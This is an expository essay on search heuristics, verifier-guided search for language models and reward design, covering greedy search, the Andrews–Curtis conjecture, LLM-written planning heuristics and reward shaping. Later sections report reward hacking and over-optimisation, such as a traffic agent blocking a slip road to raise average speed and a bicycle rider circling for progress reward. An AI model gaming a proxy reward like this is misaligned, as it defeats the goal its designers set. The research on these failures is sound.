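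Wilt and Ruml calculated τ for ten puzzles and navigation problems. Greedy search explored fewer states than A* or any compromise between the two in six of them, while a compromise did better in the other four. The heuristic's average error didn't predict which group a problem belonged to. The estimates were off by an average of 29.5 per cent both on a 14-disk Towers of Hanoi, where greedy search did well, and on a sliding puzzle where it did badly.

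The rank correlation τ was above 0.4 wherever greedy search worked and below 0.4 wherever it failed. This required ranking states by the number of moves left rather than the cost of those moves, because a low-cost route can still take a long time to search if it has many steps.

Ten problems are a small sample, and Wilt and Ruml chose the 0.4 threshold after seeing the results. They also report an exception, a navigation problem where greedy search did fine even though the heuristic had almost no correlation with the number of moves left. The heuristic did have a very high correlation with the cost of those moves. Adjusting for ties also raises the letter puzzle's τ from 0.33 to 0.42, which would put it above the threshold.

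Still, the measure was good enough to design heuristics automatically. A program searched backwards from the goal to find true distances for nearby states, then built a pattern database by repeatedly adding the piece that raised τ most. On the 11-tile puzzle, greedy search needed 427 states with this database, compared with an average of 17,641 with pattern databases that track six tiles. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Pevný and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for heuristics learned from solved problems and extend it to A*.

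A heuristic could rank nearly every state correctly and still have a deep local minimum (a local optimum when low values are good) right beside the starting state. An average over all pairs can miss this, so Wilt and Ruml also look at how the estimate changes along paths to the goal. Greedy search does well if it can reach the goal from any state without the estimate having to rise. If the estimate must rise, a small rise is better than a large one, because the search first explores everything below that level.

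Plateaus need a separate check, because a heuristic that gives 0 to every state has no local minima but is useless. The planning researcher Jörg Hoffmann measured how far a search has to go from a plateau to find a better state, and greedy methods do well where that distance is short. Hoffmann also offered an explanation for the success of the FF heuristic, one of the most widely used in planning. FF solves a simplified task in which actions never undo anything, and uses the number of actions in that solution as its estimate. In many standard planning problems, the ideal version of this estimate has no local minima.

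### When the search handles whole sets of states

Planning researchers also use "symbolic search" more narrowly, for methods that process large sets of states together. These methods usually represent a set with a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that determines whether a state belongs to the set. Identical parts of the chart are stored only once, so a small diagram can describe a huge set.

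The size of the diagram depends on how regular the set is, not on how many states it contains. For example, if each state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, the diagram for the set of all 1,048,576 states needs no questions, because the answer is always "accept". The set of states in which the last ten facts repeat the first ten has only 1,024 members, but its diagram is far larger if the facts are checked in order. Halfway through, it needs 1,024 separate boxes, one for each combination of the first ten answers.

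Heuristics are meant to let a search leave states out. The decision-diagram version of A* splits each set into groups of states with the same g and h, and searches the most promising group first. Earlier researchers blamed its slowness mostly on splitting the sets. Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller (2020), in *When Perfect Is Not Good Enough*, found a more basic problem. They proved that even a perfect heuristic, which gives the exact distance to the goal from every state, can make the search exponentially slower.

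*Operator-Potential Heuristics for Symbolic Search* (2022) attributes this mainly to the effect in the example above, that fewer states can need a larger diagram. A useful heuristic for this kind of search must therefore divide the states into groups that have compact diagrams. It must also be computable for a whole set at once, since evaluating states one at a time would lose the method's advantage. Blind search from both ends avoids these difficulties and was the dominant approach when Speck and colleagues wrote.

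### A score for a mathematical conjecture

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1965, can be used to test a natural score. In its simplest form, it concerns pairs of words written with the letters x and y and their inverses, x⁻¹ and y⁻¹. A letter cancels when it stands next to its inverse, so xyy⁻¹ is just x. In each pair, declaring both words equal to the empty word makes every other word equal to the empty word too. Mathematicians call such a pair a *balanced presentation of the trivial group*.

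There are three kinds of move:

- invert a word, by reversing it and inverting each letter
- attach one word to the end of the other
- put a letter in front of a word and its inverse at the end

The conjecture is that these moves can turn every such pair into the pair x, y. For example, if the words are yx and y, putting y⁻¹ before yx and y after it gives xy. Inverting the other word gives y⁻¹, and attaching that to the end of xy leaves x. Inverting y⁻¹ then restores y.

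The obvious score is the total number of letters, which is 2 at the goal. In the example, its successive values are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Like the count of correct letters, it reaches its best value only at the goal or at trivial variants of it, such as x and y⁻¹.

*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues, 2024) tested this score on 1,190 pairs from a well-known family of possible counterexamples. Breadth-first search solved 278 of them within a million states. Greedy search, which always explored the shortest pair next, solved 533 within the same limit.

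Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Hump Problem*, kept the score but changed the moves. A *substitution* treats both words as rings and inserts one into the other at a point where at least one letter cancels, which combines many basic moves into one. They also counted pairs that differ only by rotation or inversion as the same state. The results were very different:

| Search | State budget | Pairs solved, out of 1,190 |
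|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, basic moves | 1,000,000 | 278 |
| Shortest first, basic moves | 1,000,000 | 533 |
| Shortest first, substitutions | 614 | 533 |
| Shortest first, substitutions | 10,000 | 604 |
| Shortest first, substitutions | 1,000,000 | 640 |
| Shortest first, substitutions | 10,000,000 | 640 |

Larger steps cut the number of states by a factor of about 1,600 without changing how the search scores each state. These steps work much like Korf's macros for Rubik's Cube. But multiplying the largest budget by ten solved no more pairs, and 550 remain unsolved. Either they have no solution, which would disprove the conjecture, or their solutions lie where this search doesn't reach.

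A length-guided search is bad at finding solutions in which the pair must first grow longer. In most of the solutions that Shehper and colleagues found with basic moves, the pair never became longer than it was at the start, and the largest increase was five letters, although the search allowed far more. This is little evidence about the unsolved pairs, because a search that always prefers short pairs will reach its limit of a million states before it tries a long detour through longer ones. It therefore mostly solves pairs that need no such detour.

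Even if the length never exceeds its starting value, it doesn't necessarily fall steadily. *Distance Metric Ensemble Learning and the Andrews-Curtis Conjecture* (2016) notes that length goes up and down a great deal on the way to a solution. Mathematicians have also proved that some solvable pairs need an enormous number of moves. For a pair with 13 letters, the formula behind that result gives 65,536 moves, while computer searches had found only solutions of under 1,000 moves.

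Fagan and colleagues show that a search guided by the score can miss a solution that exists. They take an easy pair and relabel it, for example by replacing every x with xy. The old solution still works with a few extra steps at the end, so the new pair is solvable. But the intermediate words may now be much longer, and greedy search struggles to find the solution. They trained a program to choose relabellings that make pairs hard, and used it to produce more than a million difficult pairs, all known to be solvable.

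The relabelling trick also leads to a better score. The *automorphic number* of a word is the shortest length that any relabelling can give it, and the new score is the sum of these numbers for the two words. A search can detect success sooner with this score, because a pair is certainly solvable once either word has an automorphic number of 1. This was already true of 98 of the 1,190 pairs before any search.

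On pairs that both scores could solve, the new one often needed fewer states and found shorter solutions. But it took about 100 times as long to compute at each step, and it solved no additional pairs. Fagan and colleagues suggest that the slow computation left too small a budget for the search. This is plausible, since a score that is 100 times slower has to reduce the number of states by 99 per cent just to take the same total time. However, ten million states didn't help the length score with the 550 remaining pairs, so a larger budget might not help the new score either.

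A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found detours that greedy search missed. On harder pairs that both methods solved, the network's solutions were nearly always shorter. But it solved at most 610 pairs, all among the 640.

The shortest unsolved pair comes from the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy and has 13 letters. One exhaustive search found no solution in which both words stay within 20 letters. Shehper and colleagues reported six pairs of 14 letters that their greedy search could not solve, and proved four of them equivalent to the 13-letter pair. According to *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (2026), the largest collection of solved pairs still included none of the six in July 2026. The conjecture was also still open then.

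A score can be useful even when it doesn't lead to the goal. Shehper and colleagues ran greedy search on a 17-letter pair from the same series as the 13-letter one. After 20 million states, the search had shortened the pair only to 16 letters. By studying the moves that removed that one letter, they proved that every longer pair in the series can also be shortened.

### Heuristics written by language models

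Designing a good heuristic by hand has often taken years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write them. For each of eight types of planning problem, a model wrote 25 heuristics in Python. The researchers tried them all on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. On 720 larger test tasks, greedy search solved 373 with heuristics from DeepSeek R1, 243 with the FF heuristic and 120 with no guidance. Heuristics from four of the five models beat FF.

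Counting solved tasks identifies a good heuristic but doesn't show why a bad one fails. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) gave the model more specific feedback. They wanted *direct* heuristics, with which a hill climber starting at the initial state and accepting only improvements can never get stuck. A program follows every improving path until it finds a state with no better neighbour. It then prompts the model for a new heuristic, giving it that state and the old heuristic's estimates for the state and its neighbours.

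In the letter puzzle, the count of correct letters would fail this test at CBAD, because CBAD is a local optimum. A model might then try counting the pairs of letters that are in the wrong order. This count passes, because every unsolved row has two neighbouring letters in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the count by one. The count also equals the exact distance to the solution.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the process took 3.4 attempts on average, compared with the fixed 25 in the earlier method. Sokoban was harder and took about nine. The finished heuristics were direct on nearly all the test tasks, many of which were much larger than the training tasks. Using these heuristics, hill climbing alone solved more test tasks than the earlier method did with greedy search. A heuristic passed the check if the program found no fault within 30 seconds, so passing is strong evidence but not proof.

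The results are less encouraging when a model writes the whole solver. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, with 4,577 specific cases in total. The models either wrote their own search in Python or used one of two languages to describe the problem to an existing solver. Some prompts asked only for a correct program, while others also asked for efficiency and suggested standard ways to achieve it.

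Asking for efficiency made the typical program only 3 to 12 per cent faster. It raised the share of cases solved correctly in five of the nine combinations of model and method, and lowered it in four. The largest change in this share was a fall from 44 to 37 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with an existing solver. More worryingly, the share of returned answers that were wrong rose in eight of the nine combinations.

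Wang and colleagues call this the *heuristic trap*. Some programs replaced a complete search with a quick approximation. Others added limits that could exclude the right answer because the model had not checked them, or extra constraints that overwhelmed the solver. The two stronger models' averages changed little, so the trap seems to involve serious failures on some problems rather than a general decline.

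These findings are consistent because a bad heuristic can do different kinds of damage in the two settings. In a planner, the heuristic only decides which state to explore next. The planner still generates every move by the rules and checks whether the goal has been reached, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce a false solution. In a program that the model writes from scratch, an attempted shortcut can change which answers the program considers. The planning researchers also tested their heuristics before using them. The solvers got up to four rounds of repair, but the checks covered only whether the program ran, finished in time and returned an answer in the right format, not whether the answer was correct.

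### Searching without the objective

If a score leads into dead ends, a more radical remedy is to ignore it. Lehman and Stanley tried this on their maze, where straight-line distance to the exit draws a robot into dead ends. Their *novelty search* evolves controllers for the robot and rewards each one for ending up somewhere new. The reward is the average distance from the robot's final position to the k nearest positions where other robots have ended up:

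novelty(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, x₁) + … + dist(x, x_k)]

In novelty search, stopping in a dead end earns almost no reward once many robots have stopped there, so the search spreads through the rest of the maze. On the harder of the two mazes, novelty search found a controller that could reach the exit in 39 of its 40 runs, compared with three for evolution that scored robots by their distance to the exit.

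The result depends heavily on the maze. Its walls limit where the robot can go, and two coordinates describe where it stopped, so a search that keeps finding new places will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze, and both methods nearly always failed. An Andrews–Curtis search would have the same problem, since there are always longer new words to find. Describing a robot by its final position also relies on a good deal of knowledge about what matters in a maze. The novelty test in Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner needs less of this knowledge, because it counts only new facts within a state.

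Later methods, known as *quality-diversity* search, use the objective again but also preserve variety among candidates. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, sorts candidates into a grid by behavior and keeps the best one in each cell. Candidates compete only within their cell, so an unusual approach can survive while it is still worse than the best candidate overall.

Gestrin and Seipp used MAP-Elites to evolve heuristics that work for any planning problem, with language models rewriting the code. Their grid sorts heuristics by how well they guide the search and how quickly they run, so it keeps both slow, well-informed heuristics and fast, crude ones. The same trade-off between guidance and speed decided the outcome for the automorphic number. On types of problem not used during evolution, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than any of the hand-made heuristics they compared it with.

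The evolution did better starting from a blind heuristic, which gives no guidance, than from FF. The blind start led to a wider variety of programs, and some of the best were still versions of FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that diversity mattered more than a better starting point, although they ran each configuration only three times.

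## Do stronger searchers gain less from an imperfect score?

If the staged score really did lower GPT-5's pass rate on the short cubes, the result needs explaining, because GPT-5 could have ignored the score and searched exactly as it did in the no-reward condition.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sketches the proof and traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

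Suppose the agent is unsure which of several hypotheses H_i is true, and action j is worth u_ij if H_i is true. If it acts immediately, its expected value is

max_j Σ_i P(H_i) u_ij

If it first makes an observation with possible outcomes E_k, it can choose the best action separately for each outcome. Its expected value is then

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because the agent can take the same action whatever the outcome, which gives exactly the first quantity. As the statistician Leonard Savage put it, in a line Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation." The second quantity is larger only if some outcome would change the agent's choice.

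The theorem already suggests that strong searchers should gain less. Suppose a searcher has to choose between two moves, one of which is right, and a score points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. These are the searcher's chances of choosing correctly:

| Searcher's own accuracy | Ignores the score | Weighs it correctly | Always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
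| 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The weak searcher gains 15 points by following the score. The two strong ones should trust their own judgement whenever it disagrees with the score, so the score never changes what they do and is worth nothing to them. If they follow it anyway, they lose 10 and 20 points. (Real scores are less uniform than this. A sticker score of 54 proves that the cube is solved, and even an excellent searcher can use a signal like that.)

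So a score can hurt a capable agent only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Good assumed that "collecting and using" the evidence would take negligible resources, but GPT-5 used six of its 20 steps on the staged score in the run that stalled. The theorem also assumes that the agent weighs the evidence correctly and that its preferences stay the same. A language model might overrate a number that its instructions call a reward, or start maximising it for its own sake.

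Wheeler describes other exceptions, but they don't seem to apply here. In one game, a player earns 2 when neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 after learning it, because the opponent knows that the player is informed and changes strategy. A cube solver has no such opponent. Wheeler also argues that the principle can fail for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

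An ideal reasoner given the cube's string could work out the reward for itself, so any effect, good or bad, that the reward has on a real agent given the string comes from that agent's limits.

### Choosing a reward to suit a limited agent

Designers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues instead took an evolutionary view and asked which rewards would make an agent successful across environments. Those rewards may differ from success itself. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) gives the example of people who still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless. The fear looks irrational, but a general fear of snakes makes up for people's poor ability to tell them apart.

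Sorg wrote the designer's choice as an optimisation problem:

R* = arg max_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

Here G(R) is an agent guided by the reward R, and M is its environment. Together they produce a history h, whose value to the designer is U(h). The best reward, R*, is the one in the available set 𝓡 that leads to the highest expected U. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own objective, R* does at least as well as that objective.

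An unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. Sorg defines such an agent as one that can choose any possible rule for turning histories into actions. Those rules include the best one for the designer's objective, and no reward can improve on it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had only conjectured this in an earlier paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010).

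Sorg tested the idea on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead, and from the worst position it needs to plan eight moves to reach the worm. If it plans fewer, every move can look equally good, so the bird wanders at random.

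Sorg therefore added a second reward for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently from the same position:

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of time steps since the bird last took that action there. This has nothing to do with worms, but it makes the bird explore systematically until a worm comes within view. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg searched for the best mixture of the two rewards, then ran the bird for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

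At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward could help it. At depths 8 and 9 the plain reward for worms was already optimal. The mixture helped at depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as looking two moves further ahead. Agents of middling ability, which could act on guidance but still needed it, benefited most.

This is good evidence that a reward can stop helping as an agent becomes stronger. It provides little information about harm, because Sorg found a new mixture for every depth and always included the plain reward among the candidates. The cube study instead gave every agent the same three scores. A score that suits one agent may not suit another, and Sorg's experiment doesn't measure how much harm a mismatch does.

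The kind of limit an agent has also matters. In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached the worm's location, and it couldn't remember where it had already looked. With the plain reward, it kept returning to the same empty place and ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, whereas moving at random would have yielded one every 167. With the best mixture, it ate one every 13 steps, and an agent with a proper memory ate one every nine.

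So a strong planner with a poor view of the world gained a great deal from a reward that its designer didn't value for its own sake. GPT-5, the strongest searcher in the cube study's reward experiment, also gained most from the scores when it had to read the cube from pictures.

Time is another limit. One of Sorg's other simulated agents could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or learn the harder task of using them to catch fish, worth 1 each. The best reward led the agent to eat worms almost exclusively when it had 25,000 steps or fewer, and to fish when it had 26,000 or more. The designer wanted the same thing in both cases, but learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, and the shorter runs left too little time afterwards to make up for them.

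*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) built on this work with a method that learns how much weight to give a designer's heuristic reward. An outer process evaluates each weighting by the behaviour it produces on the original task, and can reduce the weight to zero. In effect, the method lets a learning algorithm ignore unhelpful evidence, which Good's theorem assumes an agent can already do. A language model that reads a reward partway through a task has to decide how much weight to give it without hundreds of trial runs.

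### More search with the same verifier

Mathematical problem-solving tests a fixed, imperfect score more directly. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares two ways of using extra computation. In *repeated sampling*, a language model writes several complete solutions independently. In *verifier-guided search*, it writes many versions of the first step, a second model (the verifier) scores them, and only the best go on to a second step. This is the beam search described earlier, with solution steps in place of moves.

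Yu and colleagues tested two language models with seven billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used two kinds of verifier. An *outcome value model* estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and a *process reward model* judged whether each step was correct.

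The measure was *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. Coverage is a sensible measure when right answers are easy to check, as with a solved cube or a computer-checked proof. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but the search generated eight candidates for every one it kept, so it used far more computation.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions the search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome model at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The pattern was the same for both language models.

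These are the differences on MATH for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. A positive number means that search did better:

| Difficulty | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
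| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

When each method produced one solution, the verifier helped most on problems of moderate difficulty. The easiest problems left less room for improvement, and on the hardest ones the model was less likely to write a good step for the verifier to choose. This resembles the hump in Sorg's planning experiment. At 32 solutions, the verifier did the least harm on the easiest problems, but both methods probably solved most of these, which may have left less room for a difference.

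The losses were larger on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of training, the outcome model's lead at one solution shrank from 7.0 points to 1.2, and its deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8.

They examined failed searches that had used the outcome model. At each step, they completed every partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the test, the search had produced at least one valid partial solution at some step and then discarded all the valid ones. In the rest, the language model had failed to write a valid step.

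Those percentages probably overstate somewhat the share of failures caused by the verifier. A poor partial solution counts as valid if one of its 16 completions on MATH reaches the right number by chance, and ranking it low may be correct. Keeping it would not have guaranteed a solution either. Still, the conclusion would change only if the verifier were not at fault in most of these cases.

A simple calculation shows how discarding good paths can turn an early lead into a deficit. Suppose each independent attempt has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem. Then n attempts solve

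1 − 0.8^n

of the problems, or 20 per cent with one attempt, 83 per cent with eight and 97 per cent with 16. Now suppose that a verifier raises the success rate with one solution to 45 per cent, but that on 15 per cent of the problems it always ranks the good paths too low. The search can never solve more than 85 per cent, so repeated sampling overtakes it by the ninth attempt at the latest. In practice, keeping more paths gives the good ones a better chance of surviving. Yu and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap between their verifiers and a perfect one, but a large gap remained even when the search kept 16.

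Yu and colleagues also tried relying less on the verifier. Choosing paths at random, with better odds for higher scores, kept a valid path more often in every setting they tested, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, the choices that came closest to ignoring the scores worked best. Another method completed each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the finished version. This worked best when the partial solution's original score was ignored. In these tests, they measured how often a valid path survived each step, not how many problems the search went on to solve.

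Searches with one path and with 32 paths use the same language model to write the steps and the same verifier, which makes the same mistakes, so the reversal doesn't show that stronger agents gain less from a score. A more capable agent might write steps good enough that even a careless choice among them would do, or it might notice that a promising step had received a low score. We can treat easy problems as a rough substitute for capability, since the model is strongest relative to the task there. By that measure, the verifier did less harm to the stronger searcher at 32 solutions.

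### Committing too early

Discarding a good path does the most harm at the start of a search, because every later step depends on it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that require following several links through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The agent, usually the small model Llama 3.1 8B, received a part of the network guaranteed to contain a path to the answer.

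Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing links, using the same model and scores. One took the link with the highest score, one ran a beam search, and one looked ahead along possible paths before choosing. The first method's accuracy fell quickly as paths got longer. Beam search helped only a little, while the look-ahead method lost much less accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then added traps, links that scored well immediately but led to poor regions of the network. The single-step method and beam search often chose a trap as their first link. All three methods did equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and all three failed when forced to start with a trap, so most of the difference between them came from that first choice.

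A wider beam can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a search keeps 100 paths, and the first step offers 100 dead ends that all score higher than the one move that leads to the goal. The search drops that move before exploring where it leads. Enough dead ends will defeat a beam of any fixed width. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path in some environments where choosing by immediate scores earns no reward.

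The second result slightly favors lookahead because, in the proof, the lookahead agent adds up the actual rewards along each simulated path, while the other agents see only a score that may be unrelated to those rewards. An adversary could also place the reward one step beyond the distance the agent can see. This happened without an adversary on the cube where GPT-5's climbing program stalled, because the program looked two turns ahead and needed to look three.

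Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are different abilities. They propose a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible futures, chooses one action based on the results, and then plans again from the new state. They report that Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed the much larger GPT-4o using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If that holds more widely, how an agent uses a score can matter more than the strength of the model.

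However, they define reasoning as choosing the step with the best immediate score, and the conclusion nearly follows from that definition. Language models can consider later consequences when they reason in writing, and GPT-5 wrote programs that looked ahead. Only a narrower conclusion carries over to the cube, which is that an agent that commits to a high-scoring step early may not recover, however good its later choices are.

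### Dense rewards for a weaker model

If strong agents gain little from a score, weak ones should gain more. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* that dense rewards matched to the task improved the decisions of Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small model with 12 billion parameters. As in the cube study, the model read the rewards but was not trained on them. The paper's detailed results support this claim less well than its summary suggests.

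One task was Messenger, a game in which the agent has to pick up a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. The original game rewarded only those two events. Wong and colleagues added a small reward for each step closer to the current target and increased the rewards for picking up and delivering the message. These are the shares of games in which each agent succeeded:

| Agent | Picked up message, before | Picked up message, after | Delivered it, before | Delivered it, after |
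|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 7.0% | 21.5% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Reflection on past moves | 2.0% | 16.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Reflection and evolving rules | 5.1% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Reflection and planning | 7.8% | 27.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Random moves | 5.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Pick-ups rose sharply, even for the agent that moved at random, which couldn't have responded to any reward. Before the change, every agent had exactly the same percentage for pick-ups as for deliveries, although some agents surely picked up a message and then failed to deliver it. The most likely explanation is that pick-ups were counted differently in the two conditions. Deliveries, which were the point of the game, fell for three of the four language-model agents.

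The other task was the Towers of Hanoi, where the new reward gave the agent a point for every legal move. With three disks, agents still almost never solved the puzzle. With two, the basic agent's success rate rose from 2 to 16 per cent, but the planning agent's fell from 26 to 10 per cent. The reward was a poor guide because an agent could collect it by moving one disk back and forth. At most, agents could learn the rules from it, and Wong and colleagues found that listing the legal moves worked better.

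In the same study, written aids such as reflection and planning helped larger models less consistently than smaller ones. In Messenger, adding a planner raised Mistral-Nemo's median score from −0.2 to 1 but lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 0.1 to −1. The larger model avoided the enemy so cautiously that it ran out of time. In Rock Paper Scissors, though, the larger model gained the most reliably. These results don't establish that guidance is less useful to strong models, because each condition had only three runs and the same agent's scores in Messenger could range from −1 to 1.

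### When search finds the score's mistakes

Even a careful searcher with plenty of time has another problem, which is that searching for a high score also means searching for errors in the score. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the searcher takes the best-scoring of n candidates, the expected true quality of its choice, measured from the average, is

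m_n · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. If quality and error vary equally, the candidate is only half as far above average as its score suggests. But m_n keeps growing with n, so more search always gives a better result in this model, with diminishing returns.

Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose one candidate in 100 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. A searcher that looks at ten candidates has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one, while a searcher that looks at 500 has a 99 per cent chance and so will almost certainly choose something worthless. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It may have affected the verifier results on MATH, because when Yu and colleagues generated more candidates at each step but still kept only eight paths,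 the results did not improve and sometimes got worse.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose and then fell. A larger language model gained less from this process, partly because its answers were better to begin with, but it didn't over-optimise more than a smaller language model.

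Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found a less reassuring pattern the same year. They gave slightly wrong rewards to agents of different abilities, and the more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward but did worse on the real task. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. A larger neural network learned to hold a car on the slip road so that it never slowed the motorway traffic by merging.

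These two results are compatible. In the traffic simulation, the policy that scored best on the proxy was bad, and greater ability helped the agent find it. The language-model experiment varied the quality of the initial answers separately from the amount of optimisation. Greater strength can therefore make a bad proxy more dangerous, less useful, or both, depending on what it allows the agent to do.

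### Which explanation fits the cube?

Over-optimisation in this sense is the least likely explanation for GPT-5's results, because none of the three cube scores has a false maximum for a thorough search to find. Errors in the middle of a score's range can still mislead a short search, as one probably did in GPT-5's stalled run, where the remedy was more search.

The scores helped GPT-5 more with pictures than with the string, which fits the idea that strong agents have less to gain. But if that were the only effect, an unhelpful score would make no difference, so this idea alone can't explain a real fall from 15 cubes to 10.

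Relying too much on the score could explain such a fall. In the stalled run, the evidence wasn't free in the sense of Good's theorem, since GPT-5 used up steps to get it and its random turns left disorder behind. GPT-5 also seems to have overrated that evidence. This is the best explanation of that run, but nobody has checked how often the other failures looked the same.

Raising GPT-5's limit from 20 steps to 40 could help distinguish between these explanations. If the score mainly wasted its steps, the higher limit should remove most of the difference between the two conditions. If GPT-5 treated the score as its real goal, it might spend the extra steps pursuing the score too, and the difference would remain. Resetting the cube before each new attempt would separate the effect of wasted steps from the damage done by the random turns.

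Comparing models would require more care, because a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in several ways. It may read the state more accurately, search further, or stop relying sooner on a score that isn't working. An experimenter could vary these separately by keeping the model and score fixed and changing the interpreter limits, the view of the cube, or the explanation of what the score means.

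## Do rewards for progress help or distort learning?

The language models in the cube study read their rewards but were not trained on them. Training an agent on a misleading reward can leave it with a lasting habit. Designers still add rewards for progress because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance.

### What the policy-invariance theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues worked out which progress rewards are safe to add. Their theorem concerns a learner's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward on average. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. The theorem covers bonuses of the form

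F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the state before a move, s′ is the state after it, and φ is any score that depends only on the state. Adding F to the task's own reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

The intermediate scores cancel, as they did in the letter puzzle. If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the final term goes to zero on an endless path. The remaining sum depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the task ends after T steps, a term γ^T φ(s_T) remains. The designer therefore has to set φ to zero wherever the task can end, or an agent keeps extra reward for finishing in a high-scoring state.

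Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form will change the optimal policy in some tasks. Suppose two routes join the same two states, and the first collects bonuses totaling 3 while the second collects only 1. If the task's own rewards are 10 for the first route and 11 for the second, the second is better, but the bonuses bring the totals to 13 and 12. A designer who knows enough about a particular task may still be able to use such a bonus without changing the optimal policy.

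The best-known example of a progress reward distorting learning is a simulated bicycle rider that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described in 1998. The rider received a reward for progress towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius includes about 60 metres of progress. With the goal a kilometre away, 17 laps earn more than riding straight there, and the rider can keep going. With a difference reward, the penalty for riding away during half of each lap would cancel the reward from the other half. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that lacked the difference form.

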